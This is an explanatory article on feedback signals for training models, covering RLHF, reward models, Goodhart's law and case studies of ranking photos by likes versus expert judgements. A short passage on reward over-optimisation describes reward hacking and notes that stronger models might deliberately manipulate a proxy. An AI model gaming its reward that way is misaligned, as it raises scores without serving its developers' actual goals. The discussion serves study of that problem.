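# Choosing feedback signals for training models: user likes versus expert rankings

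## How a feedback signal shapes what a model learns

A feedback signal is any record of human judgement or behaviour that developers use to tell a model which outputs are better. Developers need such signals because much of what they want from a model, such as good photographs or useful answers, is hard to express as a formula. Likes, meaning voluntary one-click reactions such as hearts, favourites and thumbs-up, cost almost nothing to collect because users leave them while doing something else. Expert rankings cost much more because people with skill in a field have to order or compare items, usually under shared guidelines. Both signals are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the target, which is what developers want the model to achieve. A model learns to produce or select whatever the proxy rewards, and nothing in the training procedure itself compares the proxy with the target.

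### From one judgement to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the chatbot ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how people would judge a new output. In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

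Suppose a rater reads two answers to the same question and ticks the one she prefers. Her choice becomes one row of data containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, scores both answers. If the chosen answer gets the lower score, training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise that score relative to the other. After training on many rows, the reward model scores answers that no rater has read, and the language model trains on those scores.

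A judge's tick records which answer she preferred, but not why. If she preferred an answer because it had a date right, but it was also the longer of the two, her row in the data fits "longer is better" just as well. Only other rows can separate the two explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the reward represents whatever aspects of a response the judges are using, on the sample of responses they see. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

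Developers therefore seldom let policy optimisation run freely. They usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each answer the new model writes, the penalty lowers the reward by an amount that grows with how much more likely the new model is to write that answer than the starting model was. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written needs a much higher score to make up for the penalty.

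*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal new model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/τ), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Here τ is the strength of the penalty. At τ = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a small error in the reward model can make the new model almost certain to choose one answer over the other.

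Even a strong penalty depends only on how far the model moves from the starting model, whether or not the change is an improvement. If half of the starting model's answers contain padding, padding every answer adds only about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the divergence. If the reward model scores padded answers somewhat higher, the gain in reward can easily outweigh the added penalty.

Some systems train a model on feedback without going on to policy optimisation. A photo site, for example, can use such a model to sort the pictures it already has rather than to generate new ones.

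### Yes/no labels and comparisons

Each row of like data holds one item and a label, 1 for a like and 0 for no like. The model learns P(like | item), the probability that a viewer will like the item. The training rule is cross-entropy, which Lambert describes for right and wrong answers, where each item also has its own label and isn't paired with another. If p is the predicted probability of a like, the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. A model that gives a photo a 2% chance of a like has a loss of about 3.9 if the photo is liked and 0.02 if it is not.

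A missing like is hard to interpret. The classifier receives the same zero whether the viewer disliked the photo, scrolled past without looking, or is one of the many people who never leave likes.

A pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two items is better, calls for a different formula. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden score, or reward, r, and sets

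P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

When two items have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to about 88%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13, so confident mistakes have the most influence on what the model learns.

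The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning alone, and a developer cannot learn from comparisons alone whether the better of two photos is any good. The output of a like classifier does have a natural scale, since 0.02 means one like per fifty viewers, but that rate describes only the people who happened to be looking.

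Comparisons depend on the audience less than likes do. Suppose one member of a photo site likes every fifth picture and another likes one in a hundred. A photo shown mostly to generous members will get more likes and look better than it is. When one judge compares two photos, her generosity raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them, though features on which the photos differ, such as brighter colours, still do.

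Comparisons also don't record how strongly the judge preferred one option. A photo that wins narrowly and one that wins easily produce the same row of data. Lambert describes how Meta's developers addressed this for the Llama 2 language model. They added a margin to the training rule, which required a larger gap in reward between two answers when raters reported a larger difference between them.

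The form of feedback doesn't depend on who gives it. Experts can give yes/no verdicts, and a chatbot can show an ordinary user two answers and ask which is better. A full ranking also breaks down into comparisons, so an editor who ranks four photos provides six pairwise comparisons.

### Who judges, what they answer, and what they see

Suppose an amateur's photo of a ferry coming out of fog gets forty likes on a photo-sharing site. The site also pays a picture editor to compare it with other photos. The likes and the editor's comparisons differ as signals in three ways, which are easy to miss if both are called measures of "quality".

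A model trained on user likes or expert rankings learns the taste of the people who supplied them. On a photo site, the likes come from a photographer's followers, and only from those who bother to press the heart. The rankings might come from an editor who has spent years choosing pictures for print. Her expertise doesn't necessarily make her taste a better proxy for what the site wants. If the site wants photos that its members will hang on their walls, her taste could well be further from that target than the followers'.

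Likes and expert rankings also measure different things. Users aren't told what a like should mean, so one follower may like a photo because it is beautiful, another because he grew up in the harbour it shows, and a third to congratulate a friend. The editor has a written instruction, such as to choose the photo with better light and composition and ignore the subject. An instruction narrows what the label can mean, but it can also be a bad one. For example, editors told to favour sharpness would mark down photographs of fog.

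The last difference, and the easiest to overlook, is which items the judges see. The followers saw the ferry photo because the site's feed showed it to them. If the feed ranks photos by early likes, few more people will see a photo that gets none in its first hour, so it has little chance of getting any later. The like data then contain plenty of information about photos that resemble past successes and very little about the rest. The editor sees pairs chosen by the site, which may come at random from the whole archive or from a shortlist already filtered by likes. If they come from the shortlist, her ranking also leaves out the photos that the filter removed.

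A developer can vary each of these three factors separately. The site could keep the heart button and show members random photos. It could put the editor's question to ordinary members, or to crowd workers, who are paid raters without special expertise. It could give the editor a heart button and no instructions. If a company replaces likes with expert rankings and its model improves, all three factors may have changed at once, so the improvement doesn't prove that expertise was the cause. Collecting more labels doesn't solve this problem, because averaging over many judges removes their random disagreements but not any bias they share.

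### Selecting by a proxy and producing for it

The harm an imperfect proxy does depends heavily on how it is used. Two invented examples, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, show that the same kind of flaw can have very different effects.

In the first invented example, a system picks the photo with the highest proxy score from 1,000 existing photos. We assume that proxy score and true quality each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they follow a joint normal distribution. The highest proxy score will be, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen photo's expected quality is 3.24 multiplied by the correlation between proxy and quality. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 1.30, which is higher than the quality of about 90% of the pool. A correlation of 0.8 raises it to 2.59, higher than about 99.5%.

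The weak proxy is still useful, since a random pick would have an expected quality of 0, but it uses the pool inefficiently. With the 0.8 proxy, the system could match the weak proxy's result by choosing from only twelve photos. The 0.4 proxy would need a pool on the order of ten billion photos to match the 0.8 proxy's result on the original pool. For anyone deciding between cheap likes and costly expert labels, this comparison suggests that adding candidates is a poor substitute for a more strongly correlated signal at the top of a ranking.

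In the second invented example, a photo maker splits one unit of effort between quality, q, and attention-getting, a, such as garish colours or a kitten in the foreground. Likes equal q + 2a. Higher quality brings more likes when a is fixed, but any effort added to q is taken from a. Putting all the effort into quality gets 1 like, an even split gets 1.5, and putting it all into attention-getting gets 2, so a maker who maximizes likes leaves quality at zero.

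Suppose that q and a vary independently and by equal amounts across the photos already on the site, because nobody has chased likes yet. The correlation between likes and quality is then about 0.45, slightly better than the weak proxy above. Picking the most-liked photo out of 1,000 would give an expected quality about 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, again assuming normal distributions. An analyst who checked this data would find likes a respectable proxy, even though quality disappears altogether once makers produce photos to get likes.

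The all-or-nothing outcome comes from the linear formula. If effort has diminishing returns, so that likes equal √q + 2√a, the split that earns the most likes puts 0.2 into quality and 0.8 into attention. This partial loss of quality is probably closer to real life, but maximizing likes still favors attention over quality.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists encountered this pattern long before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a measure of the money supply that they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of a first-person account apparently by the British economist Charles Goodhart, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, most severely for the measures that banks had chosen to target. At a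 conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that any steady pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The reposted account describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

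Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the proxy, the number that people try to improve.

Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy selects partly for its errors.
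- Extremal: hard selection leads into unusual territory, where the relationship that held among ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: whoever is using the proxy intervenes in a way that raises it without raising the goal, and so breaks the link between them.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy and break the link.

The choice among 1,000 photos illustrates the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. In his earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant also calls it the most benign. The photo with the highest proxy score is still the best choice, even though its score overstates its quality. The main remedy is a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. A second proxy with independent errors also helps, because it gives an estimate of the winner's quality that selection hasn't inflated.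 For example, a site could choose a photo by likes and then have an editor score it.

That reassurance assumes a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, which is roughly how often enormous errors occur. They call the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is merely useless for the goal and strong when it does harm, and they find that long-tailed discrepancies favour Goodhart's law. Likes could plausibly produce such discrepancies. If a celebrity reposts one mediocre photo, it may collect more likes than the other 999 together, and a system that picks the most-liked photo will choose it.

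The effort example can illustrate either of two variants, depending on who the maker is. If the maker is a photographer who wants likes, the case is adversarial, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If instead the site tunes its own image generator to raise likes, the case is causal, because the site itself is changing something that raises likes without improving quality. Garrabrant's test for the causal variant is whether the problem disappears when one only selects cases with high proxy values and does nothing to raise those values. The effort example meets this test, since selecting existing photos by likes raised expected quality and making photos for likes eliminated that gain.

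In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study the version with human makers. They model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to clean historical data and then applies it to people who can alter their inputs at a cost. Other things being equal, people alter the inputs with the largest weights most. When the cost grows with the square of the alteration, doubling an input's weight doubles the manipulation. In the effort example, attention carries twice the weight of quality, so makers would tend to inflate attention more. Hennessy and Goodhart also derive a correction, in which the statistician predicts how far people will shift their inputs and lowers the predictions to match. This restores accuracy, but people still bear the cost of manipulation that no longer benefits them. The correction also assumes that the statistician knows what manipulation costs,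 which the operator of a like button would rarely know.

In language models, answer length is a close parallel to attention-getting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured over-optimisation, which is pursuing a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while the target stalls or falls. The paper uses length to explain the causal variant. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward through a feature that does not serve the target. The paper did not test the adversarial variant because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

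Neither invented example is extremal, because each assumes a formula that holds over the whole range. Real reward models have no such guarantee, because they learn from ordinary outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, observes that typical outputs avoid the extremal problem, but that optimising too hard leads to outputs that are no longer typical. The KL penalty handles this danger better than it handles the others, because it keeps the model near the kind of output that the starting model already produced. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists regularisation, which includes the penalty, among the remedies for the extremal variant. The penalty would help less with the maker who splits effort between q and a. Penalising departures from old habits would slow the move towards attention, but a would still count twice as much as q towards likes.

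## Photos ranked by clicks and likes: Yelp, Flickr and selfies

Yelp, a website where people review restaurants and other local businesses, shows a few cover photos on each business's page. In 2016 its users uploaded around 100,000 photos a day, so software had to choose the covers. For years Yelp ranked photos with a formula that combined likes, votes, upload date and caption.

### Yelp's camera label

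*Finding Beautiful Yelp Photos Using Deep Learning* (Alex M., 2016) describes two faults that led Yelp's engineers to replace this formula. First, likes promoted provocative photos, even ones low in quality or relevance. *Using Deep Learning to Find Beautiful Photos by Alex Miller* (Mind the Product, 2018), a summary of a talk by the same engineer, gives the example of a funny photo that gets likes but represents the business badly. Second, cover photos got far more views and clicks than other photos because of their position, so a photo that reached the top tended to stay there even after someone uploaded a better one.

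Yelp's engineers first tried to predict how often people would click on each photo. This didn't work well, because people often clicked on blurry photos or photos full of text to enlarge them. Yelp also displayed photos in many different layouts, which made click rates hard to compare.

Labelling hundreds of thousands of photos by hand would have been slow and expensive, and the labels would have depended heavily on the graders' taste. The engineers instead used EXIF data, the technical information a camera stores in each image file. They labelled a photo good if it came from a digital single-lens reflex camera (DSLR) and bad otherwise. DSLRs give photographers more control over focus and work better in dim light, and people who use them regularly may be more skilled.

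This label records what kind of camera took the photo, so no one has to judge the picture. Its main advantage over likes is that the camera writes it before anyone on Yelp sees the photo, so being chosen as a cover photo can't affect it. It is often wrong about individual photos, since a dull DSLR picture counts as good and a fine phone picture as bad. But the network is given only the image, so it learns which visual features are more common in DSLR photos and can give a high score to a phone photo that has them. Alex M. shows an iPhone picture that scored very well. The drawback is that the network will also give higher scores to anything DSLR owners photograph more often, whether or not it makes a picture better.

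The model was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect edges, textures and eventually whole objects. The engineers began with 100,000 photos and a 2012 design called AlexNet. They then trained on more than a million photos, and later tried GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014. A photo's score was the probability the network gave to the "good" label.

To test each version, Yelp's engineers judged thousands of photos themselves and kept only those they were confident were very good or very bad. Alex M. reports that each version did better than the last but gives no accuracy figures. The test was also easier than the real task because it left out every photo between those extremes. Choosing covers for a popular restaurant may require ranking dozens of decent photos against each other.

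In use, the network often gave high scores to photos of logos, such as a poster with the restaurant's name on it, which users had little interest in seeing or clicking on. Alex M. doesn't explain why, but a poster is flat, sharp and high in contrast, which may be enough to earn a high score. The engineers trained a separate classifier to lower the scores of such images, using the entropy of their brightness levels. If p is the share of an image's pixels at a given brightness, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all levels. A poster that is half pure black and half pure white has an entropy of 1 bit, while an image with its pixels spread evenly over 256 levels has 8 bits. A low value therefore suggests a logo.

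The engineers later added a penalty for small files, because the network shrank every image to 227 by 227 pixels and couldn't detect when the original was too small to be useful. They also made sure the top photos showed different kinds of content, such as food and interiors. The camera label was also a proxy for what Yelp wanted, and these rules corrected for cases where the two visibly differed.

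Clicks had failed as a training label, but user behaviour still helped with the patching, since users' lack of interest in logos was part of the evidence that the new scores were wrong. Yelp planned to combine user feedback with the quality score in its next system. Alex M. believed that cover photos had improved significantly and published before-and-after examples, and Mind the Product calls the improvement impressive. Neither gives a figure for how much better the camera label was than likes.

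### Measuring beauty and popularity on Flickr

*An Image is Worth More than a Thousand Favorites* (Schifanella, Redi and Aiello, 2015) measured how closely likes follow perceived quality on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where likes are called "favorites" and any user can give one to any public photo. The study first measured how unevenly favorites are spread across photos. Among 200 million public photos with at least one favorite, 52% had exactly one, while the most popular had thousands. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every photo has the same number of favorites and approaches 1 when one photo has them all, was 0.68.

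The researchers then asked crowd workers to judge the beauty of a sample of photos. They grouped photos of people, nature, animals and urban scenes by how many favourites each photo had: up to about five (the "tail"), up to 45 (the "torso") and more than 45 (the "head"). The tail held 98% of the photos and the head 0.4%. For each subject, they took 1,000 random photos from the tail, 1,000 from the torso and the 500 most popular from the head. They report totals of 10,800 photos and about 60,000 judgements in their summary, but their breakdown by subject adds up to 10,000 photos and 54,261 judgements.

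Each photo received at least five ratings, from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 ("exceptional"), in answer to "How beautiful is this picture?" The instructions told workers to ignore the appeal of the subject, so an artistic photo of a spider could still get a high rating. Workers came from 14 countries and needed an excellent record on the crowdsourcing platform. They also had to answer six of eight test questions correctly before starting, and more test questions were mixed in with the real ones.

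Schifanella and colleagues asked these non-expert workers a question much like one for experts and checked that they understood it, so the ratings reflected more than untrained taste. Three editors proposed the correct answers to the test questions, and the researchers adjusted them after a pilot with crowd workers. On the rating scale, a 4 meant professional quality or some artistic value. The study differed from Flickr's favourites in both the question and how people came across the photos. The workers saw popular and obscure photos mixed at random and at roughly the same size.

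The rank correlation between favourites and average beauty ratings, which compares the order of the photos rather than the raw numbers, was 0.43. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, the more popular of two random photos from the sample would also have the higher beauty rating about 65% of the time. Photos with no favourites had average ratings ranging from 1 to 5, and many very popular photos got average or low ratings.

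That correlation probably overstates how informative favourites are on Flickr as a whole. A fifth of the sample came from the most popular photos, which are a tiny part of the site, and including so many extreme cases tends to strengthen a correlation. Almost all photos are in the tail, where the number of favourites can take only a handful of values.

Because the tail is so large, it can hold most of the good photos even if they are rare there. Suppose that in a collection of nine million photos, half of those in the head are beautiful but only 1% of those in the tail are. The head would contain about 18,000 beautiful photos and the tail about 88,000. A system that ranked by favourites would miss the beautiful photos in the tail, which are most of the total.

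### Finding the unpopular photos

Schifanella and colleagues trained a model to find good photos among the unpopular ones. It described each image with 47 measurements of colour, contrast, texture, symmetry and the placement of objects, and learned from the crowd ratings how to weight them for each of the four subjects. The researchers compared its scores for photos with few favourites with those of two alternatives, including an existing popularity predictor that used image content to estimate how many views a photo would get.

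The other alternative used the same 47 measurements and training method as their own model but learned from AVA. This dataset has about 250,000 photos with ratings from DPChallenge, a contest site where amateur and professional photographers vote on one another's entries. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and the crowd's beauty ratings.

| Subject | Trained on crowd ratings | Popularity predictor | Trained on contest ratings |
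|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Urban | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Nature | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The model trained on photographers' ratings of contest entries did worst on every subject, worse even than the popularity predictor. This doesn't mean the photographers had poor judgement, because their model was trained on polished contest photos but tested on ordinary snapshots, while the crowd-trained model was trained with the same kind of photos, raters and question that the test used. The popularity predictor also used more advanced image features than the other two models, so its lead over the contest-trained model may have little to do with using popularity as the label.

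*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of a model that scores images for beauty and of the data behind it, points out that DPChallenge votes measure how good a photo is for a set contest topic, such as skyscapes. The ratings also probably reflect the taste of Western photographers. The audit cites a finding that the photos voters disagreed on most tended to be unconventional, for example because they used a technique in a new way. A model trained on average scores can't learn from this disagreement, because a photo that splits the voters can get the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre.

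In a larger test, Schifanella and colleagues used the two beauty models to score about nine million Flickr photos and took each model's top 200. The popularity predictor was too slow for this test. New crowd workers rated these photos alongside others from the tail, torso and head. The crowd-trained model's photos had the same median rating as the most popular photos, and their average was 1.5% lower. They rated slightly higher for animals and nature, 2% lower for urban scenes and 7% lower for people. The contest-trained model again did worse, with a median of 3 against 4 for every subject except people.

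The model's scores were also a proxy for beauty. For nature and animals, the photos it ranked highest were less beautiful than those ranked a little lower. Some of the top photos had extremely high contrast, which the model weighted too heavily. Contrast was a reasonable guide to beauty among ordinary photos but failed among the most extreme ones, a pattern that Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal.

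### How exposure makes photos popular

Part of the gap between popularity and beauty arises because some photos get more attention than others before anyone has compared them. A simple model, the Pólya urn, shows how large this effect could be. Two equally good photos start with one like each. Each new like goes to one of them at random, with a probability equal to that photo's share of the likes so far, as might happen if a feed showed photos in proportion to their popularity. In the long run, the first photo's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so half the time one photo will end up with more than three times as many likes as the other. If the first photo gets one extra like at the start, its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50% to 75%.

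Experiments have found similar effects in real voting. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI tools that design apps, cites a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues in which one early up-vote could raise a post's final score by about 25%. Partly for this reason, the benchmark relies on comparisons by expert designers who don't know which tool made each design. Schifanella and colleagues likewise cite 2006 work by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who found that popularity depends only partly on quality and often depends, in unpredictable ways, on how attention is distributed early on.

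Earlier reactions can also change what later viewers think. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) notes that photo sites often show ratings and comments before people vote, which encourages them to follow prestigious or expert users. Hiding the vote count until a person has voted could make judgements more independent, but position in the feed would still affect votes.

The number of likes a photo gets can depend heavily on how many followers the photographer already has. Thömmes and Hübner (2020), in *Why People Press "Like"*, analysed 15,073 photos from nine professional photographers' Instagram accounts and estimated how many followers each account had when it posted each photo. Within a single account, follower count alone explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in likes, with an average of 61%. As a photographer gained followers, equally good work would get far more likes.

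### A network trained on selfie likes

Researchers can adjust for the size of the audience if they know it. *What a Deep Neural Network thinks about your #selfie* (2015), a blog post by Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at Stanford, describes a light-hearted attempt to do so. Karpathy collected about five million images tagged #selfie and used another network to keep the two million that contained at least one face.

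He then sorted the users by number of followers, with a small bonus for each extra tag on a photo because tags bring in more viewers. He split this list into groups of 100 and labelled the 50 selfies with the most likes in each group as good and the other 50 as bad. He therefore compared each selfie only with others that had probably reached a similar number of people. He left out photos less than a month old, whose like counts might still be changing, and users with unusually large or small followings.

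The method's cutoff is crude, because the photo in 50th place counts as good and the one in 51st as bad, even if a single like separates them. Karpathy conceded that many of the labels were probably wrong, for instance when someone posted a good selfie late at night, but he expected the network to work as long as most labels were right. The trained network, with 140 million parameters, predicted the correct half for 60% of new selfies, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of what decided whether a selfie landed in the upper half was therefore either not visible in the picture or not detectable by this network.

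Despite the weak accuracy, the top of the ranking showed very strong patterns. When Karpathy ranked 50,000 new selfies, the top 100 included no men. The highest-scoring photos typically showed a woman with long hair, her face slightly tilted and filling about a third of the frame, often with the forehead cut off. Many had washed-out lighting, a filter or a white border. Dark photos, extreme close-ups and group shots came last. Karpathy judged that style, rather than attractiveness alone, explained much of the difference between high and low scores.

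FlowingData's *neural network for selfie analysis* (2015) raised the question of cause and effect. A white border might attract likes, or it might be a habit of people who put a lot of work into their accounts and have more devoted followers. In the second case, adding a border to someone else's selfie would do nothing. Matching users by follower count doesn't separate these explanations, because two accounts of equal size can have very different followers. Karpathy also released the network as a Twitter bot that rated selfies. Popular Science's *This AI Judges Your Selfie Game* (2015) explains that a score of 44.7% meant only a 44.7% chance of being in the top half for likes.

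Karpathy also used the network to crop selfies, trying many random crops of each and keeping the one with the highest score. The winning crops tended to cut off the forehead and make the head about a third of the picture, but one removed the person altogether. Every training image had contained a face, so the network could not have learned from them to give a lower score to a selfie without one. This flaw had not shown up when the network ranked existing selfies, but a search over only a few crop settings revealed it.

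### The case for likes

Schwarz, Wieschollek and Lensch adjusted for exposure more directly in *Will People Like Your Image?* (2018) and got encouraging results. They introduced AROD, a collection of about 380,000 Flickr photos with an average of nearly 7,000 views each. Researchers could gather the data without paying anyone for labels, and it reflected far more people than the 210 or so raters behind a typical AVA photo.

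Knowing the number of views also makes missing likes easier to interpret. If 1,000 people open a photo and ten make it a favourite, the 990 who didn't provide some evidence too.

The obvious score would be favourites divided by views, but Schwarz and colleagues used

S = log(favourites) / log(views).

They assumed that a photo's views and favourites both grow exponentially over time, as exp(vt) and exp(ft), where t is time and v and f are growth rates. The logarithms are then vt and ft, and dividing the log of favourites by the log of views cancels t, leaving f/v. A photo from 2005 would then be comparable with one from 2015.

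The formula still doesn't fully remove the effect of exposure. If 1% of viewers make a photo a favourite, S is 0.33 at 1,000 views, 0.50 at 10,000 and 0.60 at 100,000. The photo with the largest audience therefore scores highest, even though the response rate is the same. This would partly cancel out if larger audiences were less responsive, and there is some evidence that they are. Across the nine Instagram accounts that Thömmes and Hübner studied, those with more followers had lower average rates of likes and comments per follower.

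Schwarz and colleagues checked their score by asking crowd workers which photo in each of 700 random pairs was "aesthetically more pleasing". Five workers judged each pair. They chose the higher-scoring photo 78% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.1, and 89% of the time when they differed by more than 0.4. For broad distinctions among Flickr photos, then, likes adjusted for views agree quite well with ordinary people's stated judgments of beauty. The study didn't test agreement with experts.

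The researchers also reported 75.8% accuracy at separating good from mediocre photos in AVA, slightly above the 74.5% of the best earlier method that used no extra information about the images. This is limited evidence for likes, because they had first adjusted their network using some of AVA's contest ratings, and the competing methods differed in network design and training as well as in data. The result shows that a network first trained on likes can learn photographers' ratings well, which is useful when those ratings are scarce, but it doesn't show that likes can replace them.

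Likes are less informative when all the photos are good. In *Instagram Likes for Architectural Photos Can Be Predicted by Quantitative Balance Measures* (Thömmes and Hübner, 2018), 30 participants chose between pairs of pictures by the same professional photographer, one from his 12 most-liked and one from his 12 least-liked. They preferred the more popular picture 65% of the time, or 71% when highly confident. For one of the two photographers, the popular pictures had averaged about four times as many likes as the others. When a site chooses a cover from several professional pictures, the task is more like this one than like comparing random Flickr photos.

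### What adjusting for exposure leaves behind

Thömmes and Hübner (2020) developed a different adjustment. For each account, they fitted a curve that predicted likes from the number of followers, then scored each photo by the percentage its likes were above or below the prediction. A photo with 1,300 likes where the curve predicted 1,000 would score +30%.

One account had reposted 73 photos, usually about a year later, so the researchers could check whether a photo got a similar score both times. Agreement was 0.77 for the adjusted score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.31 for likes and comments per follower. The adjusted score therefore measures something stable about a photo and its audience.

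It is less certain that the adjusted score measures beauty. The researchers asked 73 crowd workers to rate how much they liked 270 of the photos. The correlation between these ratings and the adjusted score was 0.58 for pictures of dancers, 0.48 for landscapes and 0.28 for architecture. Two of the nine accounts showed no significant correlation.

A few photos had far more likes than predicted, up to 500% more. In most of the cases that Thömmes and Hübner checked, they found a reason outside the photo itself, such as an award or a feature in a magazine. They removed these outliers, which made sense for studying beauty, but a system that automatically promotes the highest-scoring photos would put them first.

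Subject matter also still affected the scores. Photos of female dancers averaged 4% more likes than predicted and photos of male dancers 25% fewer. The dancer's gender explained 13% of the variation in scores, while visual balance and curved lines, two features of composition, together explained less than 5%. Thömmes and Hübner treat the gender difference as a genuine aesthetic preference and note that the women often wore more colourful clothes. A site that wanted the best dance photography might see it as a bias. Dividing likes by audience size would not remove it, because photos of men and women had the same audience.

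Adjustment can remove real differences too. The crowd workers rated landscapes much higher than architecture, with averages of 63 and 41 out of 100. The adjusted scores showed no such difference, because each account had its own curve and posted only one type of picture. If one photographer is consistently better than another, scoring each against their own average hides the difference.

A more basic problem is that favourites are a poor measure of a photo few people have seen. Suppose viewers make one photo a favourite 1% of the time and a better one 2% of the time. After ten views, the first has a 90% chance of having no favourites and the second an 82% chance, so their records will usually be identical. After 10,000 views they would have about 100 and 200, and the difference would be clear. Dividing favourites by views corrects for unequal audiences among photos with enough views. For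 most of Flickr's tail, a site would have to show the photos to more people or ask someone to rate a sample, as Schifanella and colleagues did.

### Popularity as a proxy and as a target

These studies date from 2015 to 2020 and used image networks that are now old. A stronger network could predict likes more accurately, but it would still be trained to predict likes rather than judged quality. Later researchers have also found that popularity and judged quality are related but distinct. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared people's judgements of which of two images was more interesting with counts of views, favourites and comments on social media. The judges tended to find images with more comments more interesting, but according to the paper, factors outside an image also affect whether it goes viral.

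For some products, popularity is the target. *Social Reward* (2024) set out to predict which AI-generated images would be popular on Picsart, an online community for editing and sharing pictures, and used feedback from about 1.5 million of its users. The paper argues that existing datasets were poorly suited to this purpose because their annotators had mainly judged image quality and whether the picture matched the written request. Users' reactions were a more direct measure of popularity than those ratings.

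## Images judged by chosen experts: EyeEm and Krea

EyeEm, an online community and marketplace where photographers share and license their pictures, had its own staff decide which photos were good. By 2016 it had more than 15 million photographers, so strong pictures easily went unnoticed. In *Understanding Aesthetics with Deep Learning*, a post on NVIDIA's blog that year, EyeEm's head of research, Appu Shaji, explains how the company trained a model to find them.

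### EyeEm's curators

EyeEm's researchers worked with its photo curators, whom Shaji describes as award-winning photographers, to sort over 100,000 images. A photo went into the good group only if it told a strong story, had strong composition and showed technical mastery. Before sorting, the team gathered example photos and arranged them in categories so that all the curators would understand the task the same way.

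The team asked the curators to judge each photo as a whole and discouraged them from analysing technical features. In EyeEm's earlier work, models that relied on measurements such as colour and contrast had performed poorly and overfitted their training photos. Shaji also argues that photographers often do their strongest work by breaking the rules in a controlled way, which a checklist would penalise.

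Shaji's shorter account, *How We Trained an Algorithm to See What’s Beautiful*, gives the example of a portrait with washed-out colours and an unusual composition. The trained model gave it a score of 80%, according to another version of the article, PetaPixel's *How We Trained an Algorithm to Predict What Makes a Beautiful Photo*. This wasn't a hard test, because the photo had already won an EyeEm contest.

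Shaji doesn't report how many curators took part or how often they agreed. The shared examples probably made their labels more consistent, but partly by steering them towards the taste of whoever picked the examples.

### The triplet loss

EyeEm could have trained a yes/no classifier on the curators' two groups, as Yelp did with its camera label. It instead used a triplet loss, which involves two good photos and a mediocre one. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a mathematical space. The loss is

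max(0, c + Dist(good1, good2) − Dist(good1, mediocre)).

Dist is the distance between two photos in this space, and c is a margin that the developers set. The loss is zero when the first good photo is at least c closer to the other good photo than to the mediocre one.

Suppose c is 0.5, the two good photos are 1.0 apart, and the mediocre photo is 1.2 from the first good one. The mediocre photo is only 0.2 farther away than the other good one, which is less than c, so the loss is 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.3. Training adjusts the network to bring the good photos closer together and push the mediocre one farther away. Once the distances are 0.8 and 1.4, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

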